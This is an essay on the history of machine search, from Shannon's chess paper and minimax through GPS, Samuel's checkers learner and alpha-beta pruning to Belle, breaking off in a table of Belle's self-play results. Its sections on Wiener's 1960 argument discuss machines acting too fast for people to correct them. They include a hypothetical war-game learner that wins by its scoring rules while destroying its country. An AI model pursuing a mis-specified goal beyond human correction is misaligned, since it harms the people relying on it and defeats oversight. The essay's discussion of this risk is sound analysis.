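# From chess engines to general problem solvers: the history of machine search and what its speed means for human oversight

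## What a game tree is and why chess cannot be searched to the end

In machine search, a computer program solves a problem by generating possible courses of action, following them some way ahead and comparing the results. Programmers first applied it to chess and checkers in the 1950s. Later researchers combined it with machine learning, then extended it to algorithms, mathematical proofs and open-ended technical work. This history bears on a question the mathematician Norbert Wiener asked in 1960, whether people can correct a machine that acts faster than they can understand it.

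Chess is the usual starting point largely because of *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, a paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) that set out several ideas chess programs still use. Shannon picked chess because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and most people think that playing it well takes thought. He admitted that a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped that a good one would help with other tasks, such as circuit design, translation and logical deduction.

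### Positions, moves and plies

In Shannon's definition, a chess position includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which determines the right to castle), what the last move was (which determines whether an en passant pawn capture is legal), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (after fifty, a player may claim a draw). A program can work out every legal continuation from these facts. Shannon left out the rule about repeated positions for simplicity.

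Chess players often use "move" to mean a turn by White together with Black's reply. Programmers need a smaller unit, the ply, which is one turn by one player. When Shannon writes of looking three moves ahead for each side, he means six plies.

A game tree starts from one position and has a branch for each legal move. Each branch leads to the resulting position, which branches in the same way. The positions where the branching stops are called leaves. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, sampled positions from master games and estimated it at 32.3. The number of legal moves varies widely during a game, from 20 on the first move to about 40 near the seventeenth, and drops to only three or four when the king is in check.

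### Minimax on a tree with nine leaves

Suppose it is your turn and you have three moves, A, B and C. Your opponent has three replies to each move. The nine resulting positions, called leaves, have scores, and higher scores are better for you.

| Your move | Scores after the three replies | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 12, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | 2 |
| C | 14, 5, 2 | 2 |

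The best score on the board is 14, and it lies behind move C. But you don't get to choose the reply. After C, a competent opponent picks the reply worth 2. Minimax assumes that the opponent always does this, so it takes the minimum of each row and then the maximum of those minimums:

max(min(3, 12, 8), min(2, 4, 6), min(14, 5, 2)) = max(3, 2, 2) = 3

So you play A, which guarantees you at least 3 and gives you 8 or 12 if the opponent errs. C might score higher on average against someone who often blunders, but minimax doesn't take that into account. The procedure is the same for a deeper tree, working from the leaves back to the root and taking the minimum at each of the opponent's turns and the maximum at each of yours.

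If the tree extends to the end of every game, scoring requires no judgement. A win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and working backward gives the true value of the starting position. Because chess involves no chance or hidden information, and the fifty-move rule brings every game to an end, either White can force a win, Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. *Adversarial Search*, a set of Brown University course notes, calls this result Zermelo's theorem and adds that nobody yet knows which of the three holds for chess. Shannon imagined that two players who did know would look over the pieces, and then one would resign or they would agree a draw.

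A machine can play some games perfectly without search. In Nim, players remove matches from piles. If the sizes of the piles are written in binary, one above the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move loses. Westinghouse exhibited a machine that used this rule at the New York World's Fair.

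An argument can sometimes replace a formula for evaluating a position. Shannon changed the rules of chess so that a player may pass, and then proved that White can at least draw. If White has no winning first move, White can pass, and Black then faces the mirror image of the same position and has no winning move either. Real chess forbids passing, so the proof doesn't carry over. Shannon also doubted that anyone would ever find a simple exact formula for real chess, so the remaining option is to search.

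### The size of the full tree

With about 30 legal moves for each side, one move by White and one by Black produce 30 × 30 possibilities, or about 10^3. Shannon took a typical game to last 40 moves, which gives (10^3)^40 = 10^120 lines of play. He called this estimate conservative because master games usually end in resignation, while a program would have to continue to checkmate.

Claude Shannon imagined a machine that checks a million lines of play a second and wrote that it would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. That is correct as a lower bound, but checking all 10^120 lines in his estimate would take far longer, 10^114 seconds, or about 3 × 10^106 years.

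The exponent depends on the assumptions. University of Washington's *CSEP 573 Lecture Notes 3* (2025) uses a branching factor of about 35 and a depth of about 100 plies, which would make the count roughly 10^154. Alpha-beta pruning, a technique from the years just after Shannon's paper, skips branches that cannot affect the answer, but this doesn't help enough because even in the best case it only halves the exponent.

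Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position. It would be much smaller than the tree, because many different games can reach the same position. He estimated the number of positions at about 10^43, using the formula 64! / (32! (8!)^2 (2!)^6). The formula counts the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating identical pieces as interchangeable. The estimate is rough because it includes impossible arrangements and omits positions after captures. A machine that filled in one entry every microsecond would still need about 3 × 10^29 years.

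Theory offers some evidence that nobody will find a cleverer method. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reviews proofs about chess on an N-by-N board. Without a fifty-move rule, the general problem is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. These proofs concern what happens as N grows, so strictly they settle nothing about the eight-by-eight board, but Regan treats them as a strong hint. Computers have since solved smaller games, including checkers, but for a chess position with most of its pieces still on the board, a program has to rely on rules of thumb that can be wrong.

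### Shannon's remedies: type A and type B

Shannon's way out was to stop early and estimate. An evaluation function is a formula that scores a position without looking any further ahead. His example takes White's total of each item below, subtracts Black's, multiplies the difference by a weight and adds up the results:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
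| Pawn | 1 |
| Weak pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

A weak pawn here is one that is doubled, backward or isolated, and each one lowers its owner's score. The king's weight of 200 exceeds everything else combined, so losing the king counts as losing the game. If White has a rook against a knight, two isolated pawns against none, and four extra legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 in White's favour. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration and called the last two weights his own rough guesses.

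A type A program searches every legal move to a fixed depth, scores the leaves with a formula like this one, and applies minimax to the scores. The guarantee from the nine-leaf example is weaker here because the scores are estimates, and the result depends on their accuracy.

Shannon expected type A to play slowly and badly. Three moves for each side produce about 10^9 leaves. At one microsecond per evaluation, which he thought very optimistic for the time, choosing a single move would take more than 16 minutes. Type A also misjudges some positions because it stops at a fixed depth. If the search stops just after White captures a queen, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, even if Black recaptures on the next ply. The score is meaningful only in a quiet position, where no exchange is under way.

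Shannon's improved design, Type B, follows forcing lines until the position settles down, going at least two moves deep and at most about ten. It also screens moves before exploring them, giving priority to checks, captures and attacks, and the screening gets stricter as the search goes deeper. A search four plies deep with 30 moves at each step has 810,000 leaves, but keeping only seven moves at each step reduces that to 2,401.

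Shannon warned that the screening rule must not throw out moves that merely look bad, since a move that leaves a piece open to capture is often very strong. A type B search can therefore miss a strong move that a type A search to the same depth would find. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, early programmers preferred type B, and it remained more popular until the 1970s, when machines became fast enough for type A to overtake it. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some selection added.

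### How few positions people examine

Shannon based his case for selection partly on de Groot's research, published in Dutch in 1946. Between 1938 and 1943 de Groot showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. His subjects ranged from ordinary club players to the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. Shannon cited one master who considered 44 positions before deciding.

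That figure is typical. The position that de Groot used most had 56 legal moves, and his 19 subjects seriously considered fewer than five each, on average. Five grandmasters each mentioned between 20 and 76 moves, counting both sides' moves, with a mean of 35. Five players one rank lower, whom he called experts, averaged 30.8. Both groups calculated to about the same maximum depth, 6.8 plies for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. Yet the grandmasters chose much better moves, and de Groot judged that four of the five would almost certainly have won the game from there.

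De Groot argued that experience directs a master to the right few moves. In another experiment, he showed players positions for between two and fifteen seconds and asked them to reconstruct the positions from memory. A grandmaster and a master each scored 93% of the available points, an expert 68% and a weaker club player 51%. The gap is wide, although there was only one subject at each level and the master was de Groot himself.

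A sample of ten players is weak evidence that skill hardly affects search. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the main experiment with 48 Swiss players and the same position. Masters examined 58 positions on average and the weakest of his four groups examined 34, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Average depth rose with skill, from 2.9 plies in the weakest group to 5.0 among masters. That is about 0.6 plies for each 200 points on the Elo rating scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

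The results also depend on the choice of position. Campitelli and Gobet used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and more widely, by a clear margin. Some of their counts were ten times those of earlier work. Thinking aloud also leaves out whatever a player sees but doesn't say, and de Groot thought that Alekhine had given him little more than a summary. The counts are therefore best read as rough minimums. Even so, several hundred positions is far fewer than the 10^9 of Shannon's type A machine.

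### Three meanings of "faster than a human"

Search speed is most commonly measured in positions per second. Heath and Allum's *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Belle, a special-purpose chess machine of the late 1970s, analysed 30 million positions in three minutes, or about 170,000 a second. Gobet's masters managed 4.8 a minute. That makes the machine about two million times faster, although the positions a master mentions have already been through much selection. This sort of speed makes a decision hard to retrace. Shannon noted that a program's designer can in principle calculate its next move by hand, but in practice never has enough time. At one evaluation a second, the 10^9 evaluations behind a single type A move would take a person over 30 years.

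**Time per decision** is a separate measure from positions examined per second, and a machine can examine positions far faster than a person yet take longer to choose a move. De Groot put the average in a serious game at about three minutes a move. Shannon's type A machine, at a million positions a second, would need more than 16 minutes, about five times as long. If engineers made it a thousand times faster, it could choose the same move in about a second. Or it could still take 16 minutes and search one move further ahead for each side, which multiplies the work by about 10^3. Tournament clocks limit thinking time, so extra computing speed mostly goes into deeper search. Where no clock makes a machine wait, the time per decision determines whether a person has any chance to step in before the next decision.

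Finally, **more copies can work at once**. A chess master who plays 25 opponents simultaneously has to walk from board to board and give each game a fraction of the time. With 25 copies of a program on 25 computers, each copy can spend all its time on one game. No single game goes any faster, but somebody would have 25 times as many decisions to check. Copies are less useful when they share one problem. Regan notes that chess programs get less than the full benefit from extra processors.

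## 1950 to 1965: the first programs, the General Problem Solver and the first argument about speed

Shannon described a chess program without building one. In the early 1950s the British mathematician Alan Turing carried out a chess program's instructions by hand. By 1960 computers were playing weak chess and fairly good checkers, and the ambitiously named General Problem Solver was proving small theorems in logic. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, singled out the checkers programs and argued that people could lose control of a fast machine even if they could switch it off.

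### Why chess stood for thinking in general

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and Cliff Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. They studied chess mainly to learn about thinking in general. A chess player has to pick a move without being able to follow every line to the end, and an engineer choosing a design has much the same difficulty, with vaguer rules. The three men expected that whatever lets people cope with chess would turn up in other kinds of thinking too. It was easier to look for in chess because, as Shannon had pointed out, the rules and goal are exact.

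Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) also proposed an unusual kind of psychological theory, in which a program can explain a piece of behaviour if running it produces that behaviour. Such a theory covers one individual facing one class of problem, and it predicts which problems that individual will solve and how long each will take. Newell and Simon later gave logic exercises to students, who thought aloud as de Groot's chess players had done, and compared the transcripts with a program's printed steps.

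Newell, Shaw and Simon named their 1958 chess program NSS, after their initials. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes it as combining step-by-step search with heuristics, or rules of thumb, that cut down the number of moves to explore. The program generated only moves that served a goal on its list, such as keeping the balance of pieces or controlling the centre, which made it a type B program in Shannon's terms.

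### The General Problem Solver on one small puzzle

An earlier program by the same team, the Logic Theorist, could only prove theorems in logic. In the General Problem Solver (GPS), the team separated the procedure for solving problems from the facts about any one subject. Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver* dates the program to 1957. Newell and Simon (1958) described it at the end of 1958 in the thirty-page *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*.

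A user had to supply the facts of the problem, including its objects, the operators (permitted steps) that change them, the kinds of difference between objects, and a table showing which operators tend to remove which differences. GPS then applied a procedure that Newell and Simon named means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, looked up an operator that tended to reduce it, and applied that operator. If the operator couldn't be applied to the current state, GPS set a subgoal of changing the state so that it could, and ran the same procedure on the subgoal.

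A trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online reference page, comes from a logic exercise with three letters. To make it easier to follow, let P mean "Ann is in", Q "Bob is in" and R "the light is on". The starting statement is

R and (if not P, then Q)

and the task is to turn it into

(Q or P) and R

In words, the light is on, and if Ann is out then Bob is in. Therefore Bob or Ann is in, and the light is on. You can probably tell straight away that this follows. GPS had to get there by rewriting, and three of its rules matter here:

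- Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or".
- Rule 5 turns "A or B" into "not (not A and not B)", or back again.
- Rule 6 turns "if A, then B" into "not A or B", or back again.

| Current statement | Difference from the goal | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | 1 | (if not P, then Q) and R |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | The left part has "if" instead of "or" | 6 | (P or Q) and R |
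| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | 1 | (Q or P) and R |

Strictly, rule 6 gives "not not P, or Q" in the second row, and the two negatives cancel.

The table leaves out a false start. Before trying rule 6, GPS tried rule 5, which can't work on an "if", so it set a subgoal of changing the "if" into something that rule 5 could use. It rated this subgoal no easier than the one it was already pursuing and dropped it. Without such a check, a program can keep adding subgoals forever without getting closer to an answer. The full trace has sixteen numbered goals for a three-step solution.

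Newell and Simon also illustrated subgoals with the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so his next subgoal is to contact the shop.

The table of differences makes the search smaller. Suppose a puzzle has ten operators and takes six steps. Trying every sequence means checking 10^6, or a million. If the table leaves only two sensible operators at each step, 2^6, or 64, sequences remain.

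### What GPS solved and where it stopped

According to Wikipedia, GPS could in principle solve any problem that a user can write as certain kinds of logical formulas, with paths leading from the hypotheses to the desired conclusions, such as proofs in Euclidean geometry. Like exhaustive search in chess, it was more limited in practice, and it handled exercises of textbook size. In a 1969 book, George Ernst and Newell tried it on eleven kinds of task, including simple integrals, the Tower of Hanoi, and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle.

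Much of GPS's generality came from the people who prepared the problems. For each new subject, they had to choose the operators, decide which differences mattered and fill in the table. A good table contained a large part of what an expert knew about the subject, and GPS couldn't write one itself.

Reducing the most obvious difference can also lead away from the solution. In the river puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and five of them bring people back. A program that only counts how many people still have to cross would score each of those five trips as a step backward. Someone has to find a better measure of progress, and finding it may be most of the work of solving the puzzle.

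The number of possible sequences was also a problem, because two choices at each step give more than a million sequences over twenty steps. And few practical problems are stated as formulas. The lasting influence of GPS was mainly in psychology, where the approach Newell and Simon built around it dominated research on problem solving until the 1990s.

### Simon's predictions

In November 1957, in a talk to specialists in operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics), Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion (unless the rules kept it out), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. People remember the chess prediction, and the Chessprogramming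 wiki's *Herbert Simon* records only that one.

The chess prediction was wrong by thirty years. In 1967 the best chess programs still played at an amateur level, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, in a match with no title at stake. No computer had found an important theorem by 1967 either. The music prediction is hard to score because it doesn't specify which critics or how many. The psychology prediction came closest, because Newell and Simon's approach spread widely in research on problem solving, but most of psychology never adopted it.

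Others in the field were more cautious than Simon. Wiener reported that friends working on chess programs expected one to play at master level in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own forecast because he was no chess expert. The machine Belle earned the rank of master in the United States in 1983, 23 years after Wiener's article appeared, which was within the range his friends had given, though near its end. Master level was also an easier target than the world championship, which Simon had predicted a program would win.

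The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus treated Simon's failed chess prediction as one sign that the whole field had stalled, and thought that some kinds of progress would require an entirely different sort of computer. In a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert considered whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties or implied that the prediction had almost come true. The missed date is fair evidence that Simon misjudged how hard the problem was, but much weaker evidence that computers could never solve it.

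### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that improved with practice, which GPS could not do. It followed Shannon's basic design and usually searched three plies deep, going further when a capture was pending. Samuel added a procedure that let the program change the weights in its own evaluation function.

As a simplified example, suppose the function has two adjustable terms, mobility and control of the centre, each with a weight of 1. In some position the program is ahead by 2 on mobility and behind by 1 in the centre, so the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1. The program then searches a few plies ahead and gets a score of 4. The search score reflects what happens next, so it is probably more accurate and the formula's score too low. Raising the mobility weight to 2 and cutting the centre weight to 0.5 gives 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, which is much closer to the search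 score.

A single position is weak evidence, so Samuel's program kept running statistics over many positions and adjusted its weights gradually. It used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that contributed least. Samuel fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces, because otherwise the program could have made its two scores agree perfectly by setting every weight to zero, and it would have learned nothing about checkers. He also had two copies of the program play each other, one with changing weights and one with fixed weights. When the copy with fixed weights lost, it took on the other's weights.

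In July 1959 Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than its author in eight to ten hours of machine play. Wiener gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours. Both times are short, but the significance of the result depends on how well Samuel played, and beating the programmer is much easier than beating a champion.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener gave Samuel's program as his example of a machine that "learns, or at least appears to learn". By his definition, a system learns if it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some principle and adjusts that principle to get better results, judged against a standard. Samuel's program meets this definition, which does not require the system to understand the standard or want to meet it.

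### Wiener's argument in order

Wiener first gave his argument as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed it in May 1960. Computers were spreading quickly through industry. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) counts seven general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 in 1961.

Wiener began by arguing against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People often took this belief to mean that they could step in at any time and change what a machine was doing. He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of every machine they build, but this could take years or generations, and the machine may need only minutes to finish.

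Norbert Wiener then turned to speed. Over a limited range of tasks, he argued, machines already worked much faster and more precisely than people, and this could cause trouble even if they were no more intelligent. If people work out what a machine is doing only after it has done it, their criticism may be correct but useless. His example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake, so the car would hit a wall 40 metres away however good its brakes were.

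Wiener then used checkers as evidence. A simple program with fixed weights plays rigidly, so an opponent can repeat a trick that beats it, but the same trick may stop working against a program that adjusts its weights. He described the program as looking back over past games for the weights that best fitted the wins. Samuel's program worked somewhat differently, but in both cases no person chose the final weights. People who had played against such programs told Wiener that they showed originality, both in their tactics and in the weights they settled on. Because the programs could also beat the people who programmed them, he concluded that they had escaped from "completely effective control". More generally, he thought that designers and operators of this kind of automation lack a working understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

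He was cautious in judging these programs. They were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout, and with few pieces left, manoeuvring into position matters more than direct attack. He also expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of thinking for a long time, although that level might keep rising.

An off switch can prevent a disaster only if someone knows in time that the machine needs stopping. Wiener compared the lack of such information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work normally but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient can't stand up. He also retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune* magazine, opened with the same story. Wiener's industrial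 example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they can't effectively interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and its actions can't be undone, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He also gave the example of a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring rules of those games differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine could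 win according to the rules while destroying the country.

Hong reads the article as turning Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century fiction of machines ruling people into reality. Wiener himself claimed only that this catastrophe comes nearer as machines improve.

### Samuel's reply, in 1960 and in 1981

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, except when it malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the ones the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

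This is almost word for word the belief that Wiener had asked his readers to give up. Samuel could state it with some authority, since he had written every rule by which his program changed its weights. The belief is true if it means that the program's behaviour follows from its code and its experience. But Samuel's own results count against the idea that the programmer knows what the program will do, since he would have had little need for ten hours of machine play if he had already known the weights it found.

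Two decades later the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener. Wiener had written in it that machines have no independent will and that their dangers are those of human stupidity in material form. Samuel (1981) called the paper level-headed and thought this conclusion still held. He wrote that Wiener's later writings, such as the *Science* article, showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and he judged the fears in them largely unjustified. In one draft he also credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, but he did not discuss what that might mean for the people in charge of it.

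Twenty years without the disaster that Wiener described is some evidence for Samuel's side, but it would be better evidence if machines had often been in a position to cause one. Samuel observed that automatic factories had been slow to arrive because connecting computers to the physical world was harder than people had expected, and that computers had mainly been used to store and process information. In much of that work a person reads the output and decides what to do, whereas Wiener worried about machines that act before anyone has read their output.

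### Does the argument need a machine with a will?

The central part does not. The car has no intentions, and neither does the bottle factory. Suppose that a person needs time N to notice that something is wrong, U to understand it and A to act, and that the harm becomes irreversible after time T. Then the person can prevent it only if

N + U + A < T

A faster machine usually makes T smaller, and if its workings are also hard to follow, U gets larger. This condition doesn't involve motives, so it applies equally to a machine that has none. Samuel's account of machines also fits Wiener's worst cases fairly well. The monkey's paw grants its owner's wish exactly as stated, and a machine that carries out a badly stated intention in the same way does more damage the faster it works.

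But Wiener also compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who controls his Roman master, said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and cited Butler's prophecy that machines would take charge. In those passages the danger seems to come from a machine with aims of its own. Samuel's reply is strong against them, because nothing in a checkers program corresponds to a slave's wish to be free. This was probably the part of the article that provoked him.

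Robert Fano, a computer scientist at MIT, gave an answer much like Samuel's in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine article that included an interview with Wiener. He said a computer can be dangerous in irresponsible hands, but so can a knife, and nobody proposes to ban knives. The comparison is reasonable as a point about who deserves the blame. It doesn't help with timing, because the bottle factory, unlike a knife, keeps running after its owner has gone home.

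Wiener's evidence also has a gap, because the learning programs he cited don't show that people will have no time to intervene. They played checkers, and a checkers program has to wait for its opponent. Samuel could have switched his off between any two moves and would only have forfeited the game. The program examined many positions quickly, but it could not make a hundred decisions while he was thinking about the first. The checkers results do support Wiener's claim that a programmer may fail to foresee or explain what a learning program does. His claim about the time to intervene rests on the examples of the car and the bottle factory.

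The bottle factory isn't really fast, either. Its owner had six months and could have stopped production on any afternoon, but he had no stock count. With a monthly report, he would have noticed the problem in time, even with the machines running at full speed. More information wouldn't help the driver, who can see the wall and still can't brake soon enough. He needs a slower car or a brake that works without him.

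Samuel could have given a better reply by pointing to an automatic brake, such as a built-in rule that halts the factory if more than 100,000 bottles are in stock. Such a rule works at the machine's own speed and fits his picture of a machine that does what its programmer intended. Somebody still has to think of the limit beforehand, as with the goal, and people who got the goal wrong may also get the limit wrong. But it is much easier to describe roughly when something has gone badly wrong than to state completely what you want.

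Wiener's remedy is harder to apply than it sounds. He gave no method for checking that a purpose is the right one, and if learning machines find strategies nobody foresaw, it's difficult to know in advance which purposes are safe to give them. But his warning applies only to machines that people can't effectively interfere with after starting them. Designers can sometimes avoid building those by limiting a machine to actions people can undo or by making it wait for approval. Samuel's checkers program already paused in this way, because it could not move again until its opponent had moved.

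## 1966 to 1997: faster search, from alpha-beta pruning to Deep Blue

In 1966 a chess program backed by John McCarthy at Stanford began a match by telegraph against one from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. The Stanford program searched only selected moves, which made it a type B program in Shannon's terms. The Moscow program used full-width search, which examines every legal move to a fixed depth. Shannon had expected this approach to play slowly and badly, but the Moscow program won the match. Thirty years later a machine that relied on full-width search beat the world champion. Much of the progress in between came from faster hardware, but full-width search also needed a way to skip most of the tree without changing the answer.

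### Alpha-beta pruning on the nine-leaf tree

In the nine-leaf tree from the first section, your move A leads to leaves worth 3, 12 and 8, move B to 2, 4 and 6, and move C to 14, 5 and 2. Plain minimax scores all nine. Alpha-beta pruning, working from left to right, goes as follows:

- After A, the program scores all three leaves and finds that A guarantees you 3.
- After B, the first leaf is worth 2. The opponent can therefore hold you to 2 or less, and you already have 3 from A. The program skips the leaves worth 4 and 6, because no value they could have would make B the better move.
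- After C, the first leaf is worth 14 and the next is worth 5, so C might still beat A. The last leaf is worth 2, which rules C out.

The program has scored seven leaves and reached the same answer as minimax, move A with a value of 3. In a deeper tree, it keeps two running numbers. Alpha is the score you can already guarantee, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold you to. The program stops examining a position once it finds that either player would have avoided it earlier.

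The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had looked first at the reply worth 2 after move C, it would have examined only five leaves. If it had tried the moves in the order B, C, A, it would have examined all nine.

McCarthy suggested the method in 1956 to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM, but Bernstein was unconvinced. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published the standard analysis. With branching factor b and depth d, the smallest number of leaves that alpha-beta can examine is

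b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean d/2 rounded up and rounded down. To show that your best move guarantees its score, the program must check every reply by the opponent, but only one good answer of yours to each. To show that no other move does better, it must check every move of yours, but only one good reply to each. One leaf serves both purposes, so the formula subtracts 1. For the nine-leaf tree it gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

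With 35 moves per position and a depth of six plies, alpha-beta examines 35^3 + 35^3 − 1 = 85,749 leaves in the best case, against about 1.8 billion for plain minimax. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 6 on average instead of 35. The full saving requires trying the best move first at every position, and a program that already knew those moves would not need to search. In practice, programs guess which move is best, and the guesses are good enough that by the mid-1990s several programmers had reported search trees within 50% of the smallest possible size.

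### Iterative deepening, transposition tables and quiescence search

The killer heuristic is one useful way to guess which reply to search first. If a reply refutes one of your moves, for instance by giving checkmate, the program tries it first against your other moves.

Iterative deepening improves the move order and also solves a timing problem. A program can't predict how long an eight-ply search will take, and if time runs out halfway through, it may not have examined the best move yet. So it searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, and so on. Whenever time runs out, it has a complete answer from the previous depth. If each ply takes six times as long as the one before, all the shallower searches together add only about 20% to the time of the last one. They also show which moves look best, so the next search can try those first.

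Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position. If each side makes three moves and every order is legal, up to 3! × 3! = 36 sequences end in one position. A transposition table stores each position the program has searched, with the score, the depth of the search and usually the best move, so the program can look up the result instead of searching the position again. Mac Hack Six, an MIT program of the late 1960s, already had such a table. The saving is greatest in the endgame, where there are few pieces and many ways of reaching the same arrangement.

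Shannon's type A design evaluated positions wrongly when its search stopped in the middle of an exchange. Quiescence search addresses this by continuing beyond the normal depth with captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is calm. At each step the player to move may also decline to capture, since chess rarely forces anyone into a bad exchange. Most positions offer few captures, so the extra search has few branches.

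Programs could still make mistakes at the edge of their search. A program about to lose a bishop may find a line in which it gives up a pawn to force a reply, then another pawn, until the loss of the bishop lies beyond the last move it examines. It then scores the bishop as safe, although the line throws away two pawns and the program will lose the bishop anyway. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Searching deeper moves the horizon further away but doesn't remove it.

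### How full-width search overtook selective programs

As Shannon had warned, selective programs sometimes threw out the best move. The essay *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* compares two uses of a move picker that is right four times out of five. In a selective program, it causes a blunder about once every five moves, and even a picker that is right 95% of the time has only about a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without a mistake. In a full-width program with alpha-beta, the picker only sets the order in which the program tries the moves, so a bad pick slows the search but the program still finds the right move.

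Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, spent years on a selective chess program. His algorithm solved a difficult position from his own 1938 win over José Raúl Capablanca, in which White gives up a bishop and a knight for a winning attack. It also missed checkmates in two moves, which Botvinnik had never needed to point out to the very strong players he was used to explaining chess to. When his team fixed that, it missed undefended pieces.

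Tournament results gradually settled the question in favor of full-width search. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University rewrote their selective program as a full-width one in 1973, and a later version, Chess 4.6, won the 1977 world computer championship. Cray Blitz also began as a selective program. Its programmers switched to full-width search once they had a fast enough computer, and it won the title in 1983. No selective program stayed at the top, but Awit, which was selective, tied for second place at the 1983 championship, so *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* slightly overstates the case when it calls the failure of selective programs uniform.

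People were still better than computers at chess. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, had bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. According to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, he won the bet in 1978 against Chess 4.7, but the program took one game, the first a computer had won against a master.

### What an extra ply was worth to Belle

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, and Joe Condon, a physicist turned hardware designer, built Belle at Bell Labs. The final version, from 1980, had separate circuits for each of the 64 squares, which sent out the moves of the piece on that square and detected attacks from other squares. According to *A short history of computer chess*, the parts cost about $20,000, and Belle examined about 180,000 positions a second, compared with 5,000 for supercomputers. Being 36 times faster would let Belle search about two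 plies deeper if each extra ply multiplied the number of positions by six. This is consistent with the depths given in the same history, which are seven plies for the supercomputers and eight or nine for Belle. Belle beat Chaos in a playoff at the 1980 world computer championship, and many programmers took the result as a sign that deeper search could make up for less chess knowledge.

Thompson tested the value of depth directly by having Belle play against itself. Both sides had the same evaluation function and the same style, and only the search depth differed. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, gives the details of both experiments:

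| Published | Depths | Design | Games | Average gain per extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 3 to 8 plies | Each version against the one a ply deeper, 20 games a match | 100 | 246 rating points |
| 1983 | 4 to 9 plies | Every version against every other, 20 games a match | 300 | 217 rating points |

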